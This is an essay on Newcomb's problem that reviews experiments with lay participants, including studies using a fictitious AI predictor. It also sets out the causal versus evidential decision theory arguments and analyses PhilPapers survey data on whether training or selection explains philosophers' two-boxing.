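*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments that paid people according to their choices. Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The experimenters told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that nobody could now change what was in Box B, but told them nothing about the system's accuracy. In fact, no system made predictions, and the experimenters had fixed the supposed prediction in advance.

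In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B and 59 took both boxes. In the second, which had about 300 participants, 43.5% took only Box B and about 56% took both. Talking to a chatbot that was supposedly profiling them made no clear difference to the second group's choices.

Other participants faced the same boxes, but with a random device in place of the AI. One-boxing had no advantage here because the contents had no connection with the choice, yet 26% in the first study and 15% in the second still gave up the dollar. Some people therefore one-box out of confusion, a taste for gambling or some other motive unrelated to prediction. The polls with $1 million had no such comparison group. Some of their one-boxers may have had the same motives, but the prizes differ too much to justify subtracting 15 or 26 points from those results.

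In the comments, one participant who chose only Box B expected the AI to predict the safe option with the guaranteed dollar, "so I chose the other option". If that expectation was right, Box B was empty and the participant got nothing. Another one-boxer gave the reason philosophers would expect, that committing to Box B was the only way to get the most from an accurate predictor. Some two-boxers said they wanted to be sure of at least $1, which is a preference for safety rather than the dominance argument.

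The small prizes matter to both theories. If the predictor's accuracy is R, then on the evidential calculation one-boxing is worth 3 × R dollars and two-boxing is worth 1 + 3 × (1 − R). The two are equal when R is two-thirds, compared with 50.05% under the usual prizes. When Naito and Shirado asked participants in the second study how often the AI would match their choice, the average answer was about 62%. A participant with that belief should take both boxes even on the evidential view. The small prizes also raise the threshold on the tacit-causation account, where one-boxing pays only if the probability of a causal effect exceeds one-third, compared with one in a thousand under the usual prizes.

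However, one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates of the system's accuracy. Naito and Shirado conclude that people also differ in whether they treat their own choice as tied to the system's prediction. Of the several statistical models they fitted to the choices, one that combined causal and evidential reasoning did best, but only slightly better than one that used evidential reasoning alone. They also found that people who scored higher on a test of familiarity with AI were more likely to one-box, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to ignorance of how such systems work.

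A third study used the same structure in everyday settings, with 303 people and no money at stake. In one story, a company has already decided whether to make a job offer, based on a prediction about whether the candidate will interview elsewhere, and the candidate must now decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, people made the choice that corresponds to one-boxing 27% of the time when an AI made the prediction, 37% when human experts did and 11% when nobody predicted anything. Most people therefore chose the equivalent of two-boxing, though some of their reasons had nothing to do with the puzzle, such as not wanting to work for a company that hires by AI.

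The fourth study repeated the box game for five rounds, telling participants the result after each. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, one-boxers got nothing, and the proportion taking one box fell to 31% by the last round. When it always predicted one-boxing, the proportion hardly changed. This shows that many people adjust their choice to what has paid so far, although a repeated game isn't Newcomb's problem.

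### How far "lay people one-box" holds

The table gives the two-box share for each sample. It omits the everyday stories and the repeated game.

| Sample | People choosing | Two-box share |
|---|---|---|
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 11% |
| Game show, first experiment | 99 | 15% |
| *Scientific American*, first letters, 1974 | 126 | 29% |
| Veritasium audience | over 24,000 | about 33% |
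| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 35% |
| Guardian poll, 2016 | over 31,000 | 46.5% |
| Naito and Shirado, second study | about 300 | 56% |
| Naito and Shirado, first study | 100 | 59% |
| Game show, second experiment | 92 | 66% |

Averaging these figures would make little sense, because the two media polls would outweigh all the others and the samples answered different versions of the problem. The rows are not ranked by quality.

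The usual claim that most people choose one box holds when the prize is large, the predictor is impressive, and people get no help laying out the payoffs. The evidence is consistent with anything from a slim majority to about 85%. When the prize is $3 instead of $1 million and the predictor's accuracy isn't stated, most people take both boxes, which is not very surprising given how the cutoffs move. The one-box majority also disappeared in the second game-show experiment, which is a bigger problem for the claim because that experiment kept the large prize and the nearly infallible predictor.

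The gap between trained and untrained people is also smaller in that experiment, where 66% chose two boxes, compared with 56% of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey and 77% of decision theorists. The 51-point difference between the two game-show experiments is more than twice the difference between decision theorists and other philosophers. Some of the apparent effect of professional training might therefore come from reading the payoffs carefully. However, the evidence for this comes from 92 people, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the website held constant.

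### What two-boxers would prefer to learn

Untrained people who take both boxes may not do so for a decision theorist's reasons. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* tested this using a distinction very important to causal decision theorists, between wanting to do something and wanting to learn that one has done it. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, calls an act's value as news its "auspiciousness" and its value as a choice its "efficacy". Learning that one has taken only the opaque box would be very good news, because one would almost certainly be a millionaire. Joyce thinks this explains why two-boxers can feel torn, but that only efficacy should guide the choice.

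After participants in the game-show experiments had chosen, the researchers asked them to imagine waking up after a night out, briefly unable to remember their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A two-boxer who follows Joyce should hope to have refused the $1,000.

Most two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000, including 9 of 15 in the first experiment and 56 of 61 in the second. The first group is too small to mean much by itself, but the second result is clear. One-boxers also preferred news that matched their choice, by 76 to 8 and 30 to 1 in the two experiments respectively. The researchers conclude that untrained two-boxers generally don't distinguish between what they prefer to do and what they prefer to learn they have done, and that something other than this distinction leads them to take the money.

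These answers have other possible explanations. The question about news came right after the choice, so people may have wanted to be consistent, or they may have taken it as asking which decision they approved of. Some may also have doubted the machine. For someone who thinks the prediction has no connection with what they choose, learning that they took the $1,000 really is better news, by exactly $1,000. The experiments didn't measure how accurate participants believed the machine to be, so we can't tell how many two-boxers thought this way.

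People can choose both boxes for different reasons. Causal decision theorists, for example, can take both boxes while hoping to discover that they took only one. Of the 76 untrained people who chose both boxes in the two experiments, 11 also answered that they would hope to discover they had taken only one.

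## What instruction in decision theory teaches about the problem

A course in decision theory could change a student's answer to Newcomb's problem in four ways, and a poll that records only "one box" or "two boxes" can't show which.

A course in decision theory could change how a student understands the case. Someone who had half assumed that choosing one box fills it may switch to two boxes after learning that it doesn't, without any new view about how to choose. The course could also change the student's decision rule, so that a link between the choice and the money counts only if the choice causes the money to be there. It could supply vocabulary, such as "dominance" and "efficacy", for defending an answer the student would have given anyway. Or it could change the student's confidence, so that an undecided student picks a side.

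Teaching students a new rule should change their answers to every problem with the same structure, including those without a predictor, whereas helping them understand Newcomb's problem better should change only their answers to that problem. New vocabulary should change their reasons but not their answers, and greater confidence should mostly reduce the number who decline to choose. The existing surveys give only hints about which of these happens. In 2020, decision theorists declined to take a side much less often than other philosophers, as we would expect if training raises confidence. But almost everyone Nozick asked in the 1960s already found the answer obvious. Most people in the second game-show experiment took the money after four comprehension questions and no course, so better understanding may explain part of training's effect.

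One philosopher's recollection also suggests that arguments can change which decision theory people accept. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) writes that many philosophers, Egan included, "have been converted to causal decision theory" by the argument that evidential decision theory recommends irrational acts in a range of examples and amounts to a policy of managing the news.

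### The contents are already fixed

The basic lesson in favor of two boxes has four premises:

1. The predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before the player chose.
2. Nothing the player does now can affect what the predictor did then.
3. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
4. If an option pays more in every possible state, and the player can't affect which state is the real one, the player should choose that option.

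The first and third premises are part of the story, and the second only rules out backward causation, so a one-boxer can accept all three. The fourth premise is a rule of choice, and evidential decision theorists reject it. A teacher who repeats that the money is "already there or not" may correct a misunderstanding, but a student who never had it still needs a reason to adopt the rule.

Instruction in decision theory partly concerns which "if" sentences to trust. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), observes that one-boxers are impressed by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are impressed by the thought that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. Someone about to take both boxes can accept both sentences. Lewis also excludes "back-tracking" readings, on which we imagine a different choice and then revise the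 past to fit it. Learning to exclude these readings gives a student a rule for deliberating but no new information about the boxes.

Some students accept this reasoning for a fallible predictor but resist it for a perfect one, because the choice then seems to be between $1 million and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a player who took one box would still have done better by taking both, so a perfect predictor doesn't change the nature of the problem.

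### Good news and good effects

Causal decision theorists support the fourth premise with Joyce's distinction between an act's auspiciousness and its efficacy. Untrained two-boxers in the game-show experiments mostly didn't draw this distinction. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, rejected the distinction for acts under deliberation. He held that preferring an act as news isn't really different from preferring it as an act, because the person deciding "makes the news".

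Philosophers often teach the distinction with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two isolated players each choose whether to cooperate. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives a version in which each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $3. If the players are psychological twins who choose alike 99% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.99 × $2 = $1.98 on the evidential calculation, and refusing 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $3 = $1.02. But refusing pays $1 more whatever the twin does, and neither player can influence the other. Cooperating is therefore the auspicious choice, like taking one box in Newcomb's problem, while refusing is the efficacious choice, like taking both.

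Joyce puts the reader in such a case on the opening pages of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Research has supposedly shown that people who read as far as page 3 carry an unwelcome "sucker gene" and that people who stop earlier don't. Reading on does no harm, and those who do tend to enjoy the book. A reader on page 2 who turns the page is doing what causal decision theory recommends, probably without much difficulty.

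The distinction may explain why people feel torn over Newcomb's problem, but it is less clear that it shows why efficacy should take priority whenever the two conflict. Jeffrey could agree that the player feels torn and still ask what justifies that priority.

### Medical cases

Teachers usually answer that question with cases in which hardly anyone wants to choose an act just because it would be a good sign. In Egan's version, Susan knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. The two are correlated because a lesion tends to cause both. She would rather smoke, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Egan thinks it is clear that she should smoke, even though smoking would be a bad sign, and expects the reader to agree. Egan cites no poll, but the causal answer does seem to come much more easily here than in Newcomb's problem.

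*Decision Theory*, a draft chapter from Michael Titelbaum's textbook, works through a milder example with numbers. A drinker is considering a third appletini. An addictive personality, which the drinker can no longer do anything about, makes people more likely both to order a third drink and to become smokers. The payoffs are:

| | Becomes a smoker | Doesn't become a smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the drink | −99 | 1 |
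| Doesn't order it | −100 | 0 |

Let a be the probability of becoming a smoker given that the drinker orders, and b the probability given that they don't. On the evidential calculation, ordering is worth 1 − 100 × a and abstaining is worth −100 × b, so abstaining is better when a exceeds b by more than one percentage point. On the causal calculation, the probability is the same for both options, so ordering is better by 1. The chapter endorses the causal answer, that the drinker "might as well enjoy the drink".

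Titelbaum quotes Nozick's statement of the puzzle, but returns to it only after using the appletini example to explain what went wrong in the evidential calculation. In Newcomb's problem, a brain state takes the place of the addictive personality, causing both the prediction and the choice, and Titelbaum concludes that this should make us suspicious of the evidential answer. Students thus learn the causal rule in a case where it is easy to accept, then apply it to one where many of them would have resisted it.

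Whether they should carry it over is contested. According to the "tickle defense", associated with Ellery Eells, evidential decision theory also lets Susan smoke. Suppose that the lesion works by producing a craving, and that 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Once Susan notices her craving, she knows that her chance of having the lesion is 80% whatever she does. Her knowledge of the craving "screens off" the evidence from the act. Eells argued that a player who knows their own beliefs and desires should likewise take both boxes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports Simon Huttegger's observation that evidential and causal decision theory may disagree if the predictor knows more about how the player decides than the player does. In that case an evidentialist could consistently smoke and take one box.

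Dilip Ninan, whom *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites, argues from the contrast between the cases that people who favor one box aren't reasoning evidentially, since evidential reasoners would be equally drawn to giving up cigarettes. He may be right about many untrained one-boxers. If so, the medical lesson corrects a mistake they weren't making.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, presents the usual complaint against two-boxing as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than people who follow causal decision theory. On this argument, the best explanation is that the evidential advice is rational and the causal advice is not.

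Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this is because one-boxers choose more rationally. In Lewis's words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". A two-boxer who finds an empty box never had a million to turn down. Wells supports this reply by imagining an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both, the one-boxers will be much richer, although each of them gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point with a dinner at which causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu and evidential decision theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The quality of their meals is no evidence about the theories, because the two groups were offered different options.

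These comparisons show that being richer isn't always a sign of having chosen well, but they leave open whether it is one in Newcomb's problem. People know their own eye color, so taking one box tells them nothing about the contents, and Wells accepts that evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in that case. The dinner guests can see which menu they have. Newcomb's player has no such information, and the choice is the best evidence about what the boxes contain.

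Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, argues the two-boxer's side using a version of the problem in which people can see what is in the boxes. Erica, a one-boxer, once saw that her box was empty, while Fred saw $1 million in his and took only that box. Fred ended up richer than Erica, but she agrees that he was foolish to leave the extra $1,000. Erica must then explain why her wealth should vindicate her one-boxing if Fred's doesn't vindicate his. She answers that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence, whereas she and the two-boxer Chloe faced the same choice. Chloe eventually proposes judging people's rationality by the wealth they create from what is in front of them rather than the wealth they end up with.

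This leads back to the dispute over which players it is fair to compare. Ahmed proposes judging players' opportunities by what they can regard as open to them while deliberating. Spencer objects that we could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them about their chances of becoming rich. That is a good objection to the proposal as a general account of opportunity, though an evidentialist could reply that the player in Newcomb's problem isn't deluded.

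Lewis, a committed two-boxer, concluded that the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality can't persuade a one-boxer. He imagined a predictor who leaves $1 million only for people who will make whichever choice evidential decision theory counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, anyone who knows the predictor's policy should treat one-boxing as near-certain evidence of the million, which makes it rational by the evidential standard. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If the options are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000, which breaks the tie. No such predictor is possible, so an evidentialist can deny that irrational choices could ever be richly and foreseeably rewarded. Lewis called the result "a standoff". Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), also argues that the objection fails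 to settle the debate.

Wells tries to resolve the standoff with a game in which a fair coin decides everyone's opportunities. The coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or, absurdly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor then forecasts whether the player will pay, and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast is "free", and off if the box holds the bill and the forecast is "pay". In the other two cases, a second coin toss sets it. The player can look at the light at no cost, or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

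Suppose that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying guarantees that the box holds the check and gains $3,000, while taking the box for free is worth $2,667 on average. If the light is off, paying is worth −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay whether the light is on or off, and lose $2,000 on average. The evidentialist foresees this, spends $2,000 to avoid looking, and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free regardless, and gains $1,000 on average. This time the causalist can ask why the evidentialist isn't rich, and the evidentialist can't answer that their opportunities were unequal. The evidentialist can still reply that each choice was rational when made, even though the sequence was costly. Causal decision theorists defend themselves in much the same way against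 some of Ahmed's arguments.

### Shocks at Newcomb University

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, makes the cost of training vivid. In this short play, Professor Causey shows a potential donor, Ms. Neutra, around a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether they will touch it, and chooses a program accordingly:

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
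|---|---|---|
| Touches the outlet | Regular shock | Pleasant melody |
| Doesn't touch it | Slightly stronger shock | Nothing |

Causey touches every outlet he passes because touching is better in both columns of the decision table, and he gets a shock every time. Nobody has ever heard the melody. Cats touch an outlet once and learn to stay away. Incoming students hear how the outlets work and mostly leave them alone. Causey thinks this is because they haven't taken his advanced course yet.

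A causal decision theorist can say that the course harms people in this building because it changes the brains that the outlets scan. That gives them a causal reason not to enroll, just as they might bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction is made. It doesn't follow that the course teaches anything false. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality, which would make a good education a misfortune. But the demon punishes people for their capacity for rationality, whatever they choose, while the outlets respond to a predicted choice whose rationality is in dispute.

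Elga then reverses the test. Professor Evidentia, in another building, prepares to shock Neutra for Neutra's own good. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would do so. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra 20 shocks then; otherwise it did nothing. One shock today is therefore excellent evidence that Neutra escaped the 20. Neutra remembers what happened and offers to tell Evidentia, who puts her fingers in her ears. If Evidentia found out, she would see no point in giving the shock, whatever the answer was. The device would therefore have predicted that she wouldn't give it, and Neutra would already have received the 20 shocks.

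Evidentialists get fewer shocks in both buildings. People who leave the outlets alone are unhurt, and Evidentia's visitors get one shock instead of 20. Yet Evidentia's act looks at least as mad as Causey's, so anyone who condemns Causey because of his results has to accept Evidentia's results too. Elga thinks that the situations have the same structure and that our intuitions are wrong about at least one of them, perhaps because we can't help suspecting that the outlets are ordinary. He concludes that defenders of either theory need to explain why the opposite answer is so tempting. Doing worse because of one's training is a reason to ask for that explanation, but it doesn't show that the training is wrong.

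### Arguments against causal decision theory

A course that covers the later literature will also include cases where causal decision theory seems to recommend a foolish choice. Egan was converted to the theory but later came to think it had fatal problems of its own. In one of his examples, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to live. If he currently thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, the causal calculation favors pressing. Egan reports that almost everyone finds pressing the button irrational.

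In another example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but a lesion that causes people to attempt murder also spoils their aim. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that she would hit if she shot, but only 20% likely that she will hit given that she actually shoots. The causal calculation uses the first figure, which gives shooting an expected value of 6. The second figure gives −6.

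Joyce (2012) calls these only "purported" counterexamples, and discusses a version where success is worth 10 and failure −30. Shooting then breaks even if Mary has a 25% chance of having the lesion. Leaning towards shooting gives her evidence that she has the lesion, which makes shooting look worse, while leaning against it makes shooting look better. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius argue that a rational person should take this evidence into account and may end up balanced between the options instead of settled on one. On this view, people reach the foolish answer by stopping the calculation too early.

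Spencer describes a game that is difficult even for people who have finished a course in decision theory. The player takes either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, one of which contains $100. If a reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take a particular box, the $100 is in the other one. If the predictor foresaw the envelope, a coin toss decided which box got the $100. A player who thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the $100 values each at $50, so causal decision theory rules out the envelope. But people who take the envelope always get $40, while people who take a box almost always get nothing. Spencer argues that all these players have equal opportunities, even by the causal theorist's definition, so causal theorists can't reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that the players who end up richer had better opportunities.

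*Extracting money from causal decision theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also describes a single choice in which following causal decision theory loses money on average. Defenders of the theory couldn't reply in that case that only a sequence of choices loses money.

A student could learn many objections to causal decision theory and still take both boxes. Egan rejects both causal and evidential decision theory, and regrets having no replacement to offer. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's examples add nothing to any existing case against causal decision theory, even though Ahmed is the best-known defender of the evidential theory. Ahmed's own objections include cases in which the laws of nature are deterministic. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts both that examples of Ahmed's support the evidential theory and that Newcomb cases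 support the causal theory, and looks for a new theory that handles both.

### Other routes to one box

Wolfgang Spohn's argument is a more direct challenge, because he accepts that choices should be judged by what they cause. He distinguishes the decision from the act that carries it out. If the decision influences the predictor's forecast, then deciding on one box helps put the million in it, and a causal calculation favors that decision. Two-boxers will reply that the player can still reconsider after the predictor has finished, and that this final choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

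*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) makes a related argument using a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, yet golfers who try to skip the follow-through hit bad shots, because the swing is one continuous movement. The paper argues that a rational person's psychology links the predictor's interview to the later choice in the same way. The analogy is weakest at the crucial point, because a golfer's plan to stop early spoils the shot by changing the swing before the ball is struck, and two-boxers already agree that plans made before the prediction matter.

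Viger and colleagues also imagine a game show on which a working parent wins $1 million by taking one box, and then a graduate student in philosophy takes both and wins $1,000. The predictor had asked the student only one question, about being a philosophy student. If a predictor really worked that way, the student's education would be part of the reason the predictor left the other box empty.

Functional decision theory recommends one box but keeps the causal answer about smoking, so a student can accept everything the medical example teaches without applying it to Newcomb's problem. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares argue that causal decision theory leaves out some of what depends on a choice. They defend some options that are worse in every state the player can't causally affect, which amounts to rejecting the fourth premise of the argument for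 two boxes. Arbital's tutorial teaches this approach to computer scientists and presents the "currently standard" theory as having a problem. A course based on the tutorial would presumably push students towards one box.

### What textbooks and encyclopedias treat as standard

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls causal decision theory the prevailing form of decision theory among people who distinguish it from evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who are critics, likewise describe it as probably the most popular variant. The encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory states near the start that when the efficacious act differs from the auspicious one, a person should choose the efficacious act. The entry covers objections at length, but mostly as challenges for the theory to meet, which is perhaps to be expected of an entry devoted to it. But Titelbaum's textbook chapter also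 quotes the passage on efficacy.

In his chapter, Titelbaum favors the causal answer about the appletini but is more cautious about Newcomb's problem. He gives both calculations, presents the "why ain'cha rich?" objection, and says that the reply to it remains unsettled. He cites the 2009 PhilPapers figures as a reason to doubt that recommending one-boxing is a fatal defect in evidential decision theory. (He attributes the figures to more than 3,000 philosophers, but they come from the 931 faculty members.) He also tells students about Jeffrey, who thought two-boxing was right and tried to make evidential decision theory recommend it. Jeffrey added a condition that a choice should still look best on the assumption that one is going to make it, which one-boxing fails. Jeffrey later gave up on that repair and concluded that Newcomb problems "are not decision problems". A student who accepts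 that conclusion would choose neither one-boxing nor two-boxing on a survey.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most decision theory texts are consistent with causal decision theory, but many don't discuss the cases where it disagrees with evidential decision theory. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), one of the founding works of the field, considers only problems in which the choice has no bearing on the probabilities of the states, and the two theories agree on those. A student could therefore do well in decision theory without hearing any of the arguments about Newcomb's problem. Titelbaum's students do hear them, and in an exercise at the end of the chapter they say whether they would call taking one box or two rational, and why.

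## Whether training changes views or people with certain views choose the field

Collecting students' answers to Titelbaum's exercise would show what they think after reading the chapter, but not what they thought before. The surveys of philosophers also don't show what people thought before their training. They show that two-boxing is more common among decision theorists than among other philosophers, and less common among students. But nobody seems to have followed people from their first encounter with Newcomb's problem to a career in decision theory. A study of other philosophical puzzles suggests that teaching can change students' answers within a single semester. It is still unknown how much of the difference in answers to Newcomb's problem comes from teaching.

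### Four ways the gap could arise

A selection effect is a difference between trained and untrained people that existed before the training. If people who find two-boxing natural were more likely to take up decision theory, that would be a selection effect. A training effect is a difference that the training produced, for example by persuading one-boxers that the dominance argument is sound.

The gap could also arise if one-boxers enter the field and then leave, perhaps because they tire of a literature that mostly treats their view as a mistake. Those who remain would then differ from those who started, even if nobody had changed their mind. Or people may conform, giving the answer their colleagues give without finding the arguments for it convincing. Like persuasion, conformity changes what a person says, but in a department full of one-boxers it would push people towards one-boxing.

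In December 2009 a contributor to the PhilPapers survey forum listed three reasons why specialists might differ from other philosophers: they make better-grounded judgments, people with certain views enter the specialty, or an insider literature corrupts specialists' judgment. Training can improve judgment or corrupt it, so even proof that a course turns one-boxers into two-boxers wouldn't show that the course had taught them something true.

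### Students, faculty and specialists in 2009

According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 217 undergraduates took the 2009 PhilPapers survey, of whom 40 chose one box, 35 chose two, and 114 said they weren't familiar enough with the issue. PhilPapers reported that graduate students in the survey also favored one-boxing, while faculty at leading departments favored two-boxing.

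| Group in 2009 | Took the survey | One box | Two boxes | Two-box share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 217 | 40 | 35 | 47% |
| Graduate students | 829 | more | fewer | below 50% |
| Faculty at leading departments | 931 | 198 | 292 | 60% |
| Decision theorists among those faculty | 31 | 8 | 19 | 70% |

The table compares different people who answered in the same few weeks, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind as they learned more. Suppose the professors and specialists of 2009 had once been split like the undergraduates. Their later figures could result from selection alone, if two-boxers were more likely than one-boxers to reach each position, or from persuasion alone, if enough one-boxers switched and no two-boxers did.

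| Change in two-box share | How many times likelier two-boxers must be to get there, if nobody switches | One-boxers who must switch, if there is no selection |
|---|---|---|
| 47% to 60% (faculty) | 1.7 | 24% |
| 47% to 70% (decision theorists) | 2.7 | 44% |

Both explanations fit the survey perfectly, as do countless mixtures of the two, and both require only plausible effects. Training alone would explain the results if the literature persuaded a quarter of one-boxers to switch, and selection alone would explain them if two-boxers were 1.7 times as likely as one-boxers to enter the profession.

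The undergraduates are also a weak baseline for measuring the effect of training. Only 75 of them gave an answer, so the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 58% for their two-box share, and from 1 to 25 points for the 13-point gap between them and the faculty. These 75 were also not untrained. They were the roughly one third of the undergraduates who already knew the problem well enough to have a view, and some may have heard the arguments in class.

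The survey also recruited students differently. Bourget and Chalmers invited faculty individually, while students found the survey through an email to about 15,000 registered PhilPapers users or through notices on the web. The graduate students could come from any department, and their answers across the whole survey were closer to those of all faculty and PhD holders than to those of faculty at leading departments, where majorities tend to be larger. In 2020 the two-box share among non-specialists was about 10 points higher in leading departments than elsewhere, so much of a 13-point gap could come from where people work rather than how long they have studied.

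The graduate students' two-box share was below 50%, so it was at most about 3 points above the undergraduates' share, even though many of the graduate students had years of coursework behind them. If general philosophical education steadily pushed people towards two boxes, the gap should have been larger. Most of the rise comes between graduate students in general and faculty at leading departments, who have gone through competitive hiring as well as more study. This fits selection a little better than a gradual training effect. But most graduate students never specialize in decision theory, and a course in that subject could still have a large effect on the few who take it.

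Students and faculty also differed on questions other than Newcomb's problem. Faculty at leading departments favored Platonism about abstract objects, objective aesthetic value and deontology, while graduate students favored nominalism, subjective aesthetic value and virtue ethics. Arguments about Newcomb's problem can't explain those differences. Some broader difference between the two groups, in age, temperament or the departments they came from, may have affected their answers to Newcomb's problem too.

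The survey also gives a mixed picture of whether education makes people surer of their answers. Among respondents who knew the issue and didn't skip the question, 83% of undergraduates picked a side, compared with 73% of faculty. But faculty who picked a side were more likely to say they accepted their answer rather than leaned towards it (55% of one-boxers and 65% of two-boxers, compared with 45% and 49% among undergraduates). Perhaps some people become more convinced as they learn more, while others come to doubt that either side is right. The survey can't confirm this because it questioned each student only once.

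### The same philosophers eleven years later

PhilPeople compares the 2009 and 2020 answers of philosophers from the original target group who took both surveys, regardless of where they worked in 2020.

| Same people | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Two boxes | 35.0% | 33.5% |
| Anything else, including unfamiliar or skipped | 41.9% | 44.8% |

Both answers lost about the same amount of support between 2009 and 2020. PhilPeople measures movement between answers by a "swing", which removes any rise or fall common to all of them. The swing is the change in the difference between an answer's percentage and the average percentage for all the answers offered. For one-boxing, that difference was 23.1 − 29.05 = −5.95 in 2009 and 21.7 − 27.6 = −5.9 in 2020, so the swing was practically zero.

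The rounded percentages fit a group of 337 people in which 78 chose one box and 118 chose two in 2009, while 73 chose one and 113 chose two in 2020. On these counts, the two-box share among those who chose either option went from 60.2% to 60.8%.

The same comparison did find changes in answers to other questions. In the trolley problem, the proportion who would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five fell from 74.8% to 67.4%. This was the largest swing among these people, at 5.9 points. Most swings were under 2 points, which the organizers took as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

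Totals can hide many individual switches, though. If 20 of the 337 had switched from one box to two and another 20 had switched the other way, the totals would be the same. In principle, the figures are compatible with any number of switches from none to 151. Reaching 151 would require every one-boxer in 2009 to have become a two-boxer and every one-boxer in 2020 to be a former two-boxer. That is very implausible, but a few dozen switches are quite possible. A table of each person's first answer against their second would show how many people switched.

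A more serious limitation is that these people already held faculty positions in 2009, so any effect of graduate school on their views came before the comparison began. The comparison therefore can't show whether a first course in decision theory changes minds. It also includes few specialists, about 11 if the 31 decision theorists of 2009 responded again at the same rate as everyone else.

Eleven more years in a profession with a two-boxing majority produced no net movement toward two-boxing. This counts against one version of the conformity explanation, in which working among two-boxers gradually leads one-boxers to switch. The group that chose neither answer grew slightly, so the extra years didn't make people more likely to pick a side either.

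The 2020 survey also provides some evidence against a generational explanation. If students in 2009 favored one box because they belonged to a younger generation, and kept this view as they aged, two-boxing should have lost ground among the faculty as members of that generation got jobs. In departments comparable to those of 2009, the most common decade of birth among respondents moved from the 1960s to the 1970s, but two-boxing's lead over one-boxing stayed almost the same. Either the newcomers had changed their minds by the time they were hired, or departments had hired the two-boxers among them, or the students in the 2009 survey were never typical of future faculty. Eleven years of turnover is too little to rule out a slow generational change.

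### What might draw two-boxers to decision theory

In their report on the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers write that specialists may differ because prior views influence a person's choice of specialty, because the specialty influences the person's views, or because both happen in a complicated way. They add that their data "do not speak directly to the direction of influence" or to whether specialists are more likely to be right.

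Selection could more easily explain theism among philosophers of religion than two-boxing among decision theorists. Theists are far more common among philosophers of religion than among other philosophers, and most people have some view about God years before they could take a course on the subject. But more than half of the undergraduates in the survey didn't know Newcomb's problem well enough to answer, so they didn't yet have a view that could draw them to decision theory. Selection would have to start when students first encounter the problem, or work through some earlier trait that makes people more likely both to two-box and to study decision theory.

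A student's first reaction to Newcomb's problem could strongly affect whether they go on to work in decision theory. Someone who immediately thinks that the money is already either in the box or not may enjoy a literature that develops this thought, while someone who finds it specious may prefer to write a thesis on something else. But the problem can also attract people who reject the standard answer, two-boxing, because they have more to argue against, as Arif Ahmed has done for much of his career.

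The older traits are easier to check. Two-boxers in the 2009 survey were more likely than one-boxers to be atheists and to be physicalists about the mind, as Carl Shulman points out in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*. Decision theorists were also more atheistic and more physicalist than faculty in general, so these views could lead people both to the field and to two-boxing. But the correlation between atheism and two-boxing was only 0.125. If both are treated as yes-or-no answers, that means the two-box share was about 16 percentage points higher among atheists than among theists. Around 83% of faculty who took a side on God were atheists. Even if every decision theorist had been an atheist, this would have raised their two-box share above that of faculty in general by only 17% of 16 points, or less than 3 points.

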